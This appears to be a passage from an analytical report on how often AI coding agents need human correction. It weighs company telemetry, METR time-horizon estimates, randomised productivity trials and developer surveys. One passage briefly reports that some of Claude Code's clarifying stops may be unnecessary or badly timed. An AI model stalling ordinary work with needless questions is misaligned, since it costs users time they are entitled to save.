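Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but experienced users switched this off more often than new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervise it.

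Most interruptions were not clearly corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

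If the first reason is equally common among experienced users, they interrupt for that reason in about 3% of their turns. Users push back many times more often in public logs, because they mostly complain after the agent has stopped.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, interruptions were more common than questions, perhaps because the dataset undercounts questions. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

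The figure closest to a correction count comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled over the same period. The fall in interventions is an average over all sessions, so it doesn't show that the hardest tasks needed less help. Shorter or easier sessions would also reduce the average, even if the agent made mistakes just as often.

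### Interests and omissions

A company benefits if its agents look independent when it is selling them, and if people still look firmly in control when it has to show that its research is safe. Google had both interests in the same week in October. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, while the company's safety report rated the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now. Both statements can be true, but they emphasise different parts of the evidence.

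Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual Codex users in an OpenAI sample had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure counts requests, including those the agent got completely wrong. The sample was only 0.1% of individual users, and everyone in it had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries.

A company's records are good evidence of which kinds of work its staff can delegate successfully. The gap at OpenAI between 79% for monitoring and 25% for code that runs models is too large to attribute to a quirk of the classifier. The records are weaker evidence of change over time, since the staff, tasks and tools change too. They can't be used to rank the companies' agents, because one company counts tasks, another counts pull requests and the third counts turns.

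The main figures also leave out most of the effort that correction takes. OpenAI's share does not show how many interventions a task needed, and Anthropic's average counts interventions but not how long they took. Calculating the total effort for a finished task would require the number of corrections, the time spent on checking and any later repairs, all for the same tasks.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

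Naam argues from the companies' figures that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about nine hours.

The projections are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, not on METR measurements of the companies' latest models. They assume that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so an error of five points would double or halve the gap. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon at OpenAI is 15 times shorter than that, and the one at Google is 27 times shorter.

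OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 16-minute figure. The calculation below uses METR's log-logistic curve and treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
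| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure, but partly by chance. Naam raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and this calculation makes no such adjustment. It also extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 40% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would drop to 2 minutes, and if they had succeeded on 30%, it would rise to 36 minutes. The 50% horizon changes much less, staying between 1.8 and 2.4 hours in both cases.

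This affects Naam's second claim, that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast. He bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly grows either, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. The agents improved relatively more on longer tasks, so their success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer, which limits growth in the 80% horizon. Naam's choice of success rate may therefore explain much of the slow growth he reports.

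The gap also depends on whose working time the companies estimated. METR mostly times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers working on code they know, a task it puts at 16 minutes could take 160 by METR's standard, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. If the estimates describe any skilled programmer, this correction doesn't apply. OpenAI describes its estimate as the time "a human would take", which could mean either.

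EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that the November groups are based on estimated effort, not measured time. If the classifier bases its estimate on the whole session, it may overestimate the length of tasks the agent struggled with. Some failures would then move from the short group to the long one, and success would seem to fall faster with length than it really does.

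Vague and impossible requests make agents look worse at work than on benchmarks, where every task should have a solution. If 10% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, excluding them would raise the success rates from 46% and 35% to 51% and 39%, and the calculated 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. This adjustment is useful for comparing an agent's ability with its benchmark results, but less so for predicting how often users will be disappointed, because users do make vague requests.

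Researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. They probably do many quick jobs themselves and avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, so the recorded tasks are not a representative sample of research. Researchers can also intervene at any time, and if one corrects an agent that would have found its own mistake ten minutes later, the task no longer counts as an unaided success. Nobody can intervene during a METR test, so the agent would have time to find the mistake itself.

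Naam is still right that agents do much worse on these companies' everyday tasks than benchmark horizons suggest. The gap also appears at 50% success, where the estimate is steadier. In METR's November tests, recent models had a 50% horizon of about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated for OpenAI. Applying the full tenfold correction for familiarity would reduce that ratio to about two, but it's impossible to tell from the published figures which ratio is closer to the truth.

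## Productivity trials and surveys: what correction costs in time

An agent can need several corrections and still save its user time if the task would have taken even longer by hand. Session logs don't record how long the task would have taken by hand. Randomised trials can provide that comparison, and where a trial isn't practical, researchers estimate the time from logs or ask developers.

### A randomised trial with early-2025 tools

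The best-known trial is METR's, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours and reported how long each one took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

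The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would take 119 minutes with it and believe they had taken 80.

To see where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output and reviewed it, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time (about 11 of the 119 minutes), and waiting took 4% (about 5 minutes). Without reviewing or waiting, the task would still have taken just over 100 minutes, so these two activities alone don't explain why AI didn't save time.

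The 9% doesn't include all the time developers spent on correction. If a developer found a fault by running tests and then asked the AI to fix it, that time would count as testing and prompting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to its code.

These developers were also unusually hard for AI to help because they knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models used are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much time agents save now.

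### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
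| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero change. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the table shows, because people avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Some developers wouldn't join if it meant doing half their work without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One of them avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

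A few tasks of that kind can change the result completely. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to 80 of them but cuts the other 20 to six minutes each. Her total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If she keeps those 20 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would also hide a benefit from AI. Other developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did something else while the agent worked.

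METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer data more confidently than the update does, as suggesting "material acceleration". The update calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. It also reports only total times, so the time spent on corrections can't be separated out. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and trials with fixed tasks, so that developers couldn't leave tasks out.

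### Estimating the saving from transcripts

In another analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

GPT-5 estimated the time without AI from a shortened transcript, judging how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the work the user had accepted. Rejected work added nothing to this estimate, but the minutes the user spent on it still counted as time with AI. For example, if a developer spends 20 minutes getting an export that would take two hours by hand, and another 20 minutes on a PDF version that never works, her factor is 120/40 = 3 instead of the 6 it would be without the failed part.

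The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as soft upper limits on how much more productive the agents made its staff, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In a small sample from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. GPT-5 also usually estimated longer times than people did. It tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a new session was a second try at a failed task.

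The estimate of time with AI may be too low or too high, because METR added up the ten-minute periods in which the user typed at least one message. If a developer spends half an hour checking the agent's changes before replying, about 20 of those minutes don't count, but a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in METR's first trial mostly did one task at a time, so the trial may have missed a benefit from running agents in parallel. But the seven people also had different tasks and habits, and the extra work that parallel agents complete may be less valuable. Epoch AI made a similar estimate using language models as judges, and also treats it as an upper limit because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

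### What developers report

Surveys reach far more people than trials, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received about 49,000 responses to its annual survey. One question asked which problems or frustrations people had encountered when using AI tools. Of the 31,476 who answered it, 66% ticked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45% "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming".

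Respondents could tick the first option after seeing a single nearly correct answer, so the 66% doesn't measure how often this happens. The second option has no stated comparison, so respondents could have taken it to mean that debugging AI code takes longer than debugging their own code, or longer than writing the code from scratch. Only about 31% of respondents used agents at all, so many of the complaints must concern chatbots and autocomplete.

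The same survey found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. In the next survey, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 87% had some level of trust, but the answer options had changed. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could have chosen that in 2026 without changing her mind. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. Neither survey is a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes.

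According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 76% of regular AI users in a JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers said they coded faster. But 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. If the 76% and 58% figures refer to the same group, at least a third of that group reported both faster coding and more time reviewing.

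ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports on an Atlassian survey in which half of the developers spent at least four hours a week managing AI output. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 25% in a year. It isn't clear whether developers subtracted the time spent managing output from the savings they reported. Someone who saved ten hours of writing and spent four managing the output could have reported saving either ten hours or six.

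### Why self-reports and measured times differ

METR's first trial also relied on developers to report how long each task took. They misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which is harder to judge because they never observed it. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this by comparing tasks done with AI to similar ones done without.

People who estimate their own speedup may also have something different in mind from what a trial measures. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both could be accurate if AI lets people do more work that matters less. Faster coding also doesn't speed up a whole job by the same amount. Someone who spends four hours coding and four in meetings gets through 2.5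 times as much work if an agent makes the coding four times as fast.

Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI was less tiring, which may also have made the work feel shorter than it was. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

Self-reports sometimes give the smaller figure. Several of the METR staff in the transcript analysis estimated their own time savings, and every estimate was below the one calculated from their transcripts. In the survey of technical workers, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The three-fold speed-up in that survey is still far larger than anything METR has measured in a trial. It would mean that tasks took 67% less time, whereas the second trial found reductions of 4% and 18%. Better tools in 2026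 and the missing tasks could explain some of that gap, but how much is unknown.

### When delegation breaks even: an illustration

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the first attempt costs the user 20 minutes, including review, and each correction cycle costs her another 8. With n cycles, her total is

20 + 8n minutes,

which equals 60 when n = 5. One or two cycles, the rough estimate for a typical short session in the public logs, would save her 32 or 24 minutes. Six cycles would take 68 minutes, so she would lose eight, although a task that needs six cycles would often take more than an hour by hand as well.

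In the earlier example of expected cycles, the weaker agent often broke one thing while fixing another and needed five cycles to clear a single fault. Using that agent would eliminate the whole saving.

Suppose the user discards the agent's work and starts again by hand if it hasn't finished after two cycles. A success then takes at most 36 minutes, and a failure takes 36 + 60 = 96 minutes. If every success takes both cycles, delegation saves time on average only when the agent succeeds on more than 60% of such tasks.

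The decision to stop should depend on the time still to come, not on the break-even point, because after five cycles the 60 minutes are already gone. If she could repair the remaining fault herself in ten minutes, another eight-minute cycle is worth trying only if it has more than an 80% chance of working.

The next table changes two of the assumptions. One is the time the user spends waiting for the agent, which becomes 8 of the first 20 minutes and 4 of the 8 minutes in each cycle.

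| Assumption | User's cost in minutes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 + 8n | 5 cycles |
| She can use half of the waiting time | 16 + 6n | 7.3 cycles |
| She can use all of the waiting time | 12 + 4n | 12 cycles |
| 10% risk of a missed fault that later costs two hours | 32 + 8n | 3.5 cycles |

If she can do other work while she waits, she can make more than twice as many corrections and still save time. The task doesn't finish sooner, so this doesn't help if someone needs the result within the hour. Doing other work also helps only if the waits are long enough to use. The median turn in Anthropic's records of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is too short for most other work, and people lose time when they switch between tasks.

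An unnoticed fault has the opposite effect. In the last row, the 10% risk of one adds an average of 12 minutes, as much time as one and a half correction cycles. Skipping the review to save ten minutes therefore loses time on average if it raises the risk of a two-hour fault by more than about eight percentage points. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, only 48% of developers said they always checked AI code before committing it.

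People miss faults in their own code too, so only the agent's additional risk counts against it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the share of accepted changes with a confirmed later repair was 1.4 percentage points higher for agents than for people. With that difference, a missed fault would have to take up about 48 hours to cancel a saving of 40 minutes per change. Confirmed repairs probably leave out many faults, but a two-hour fault would matter little here unless they left out most of them.
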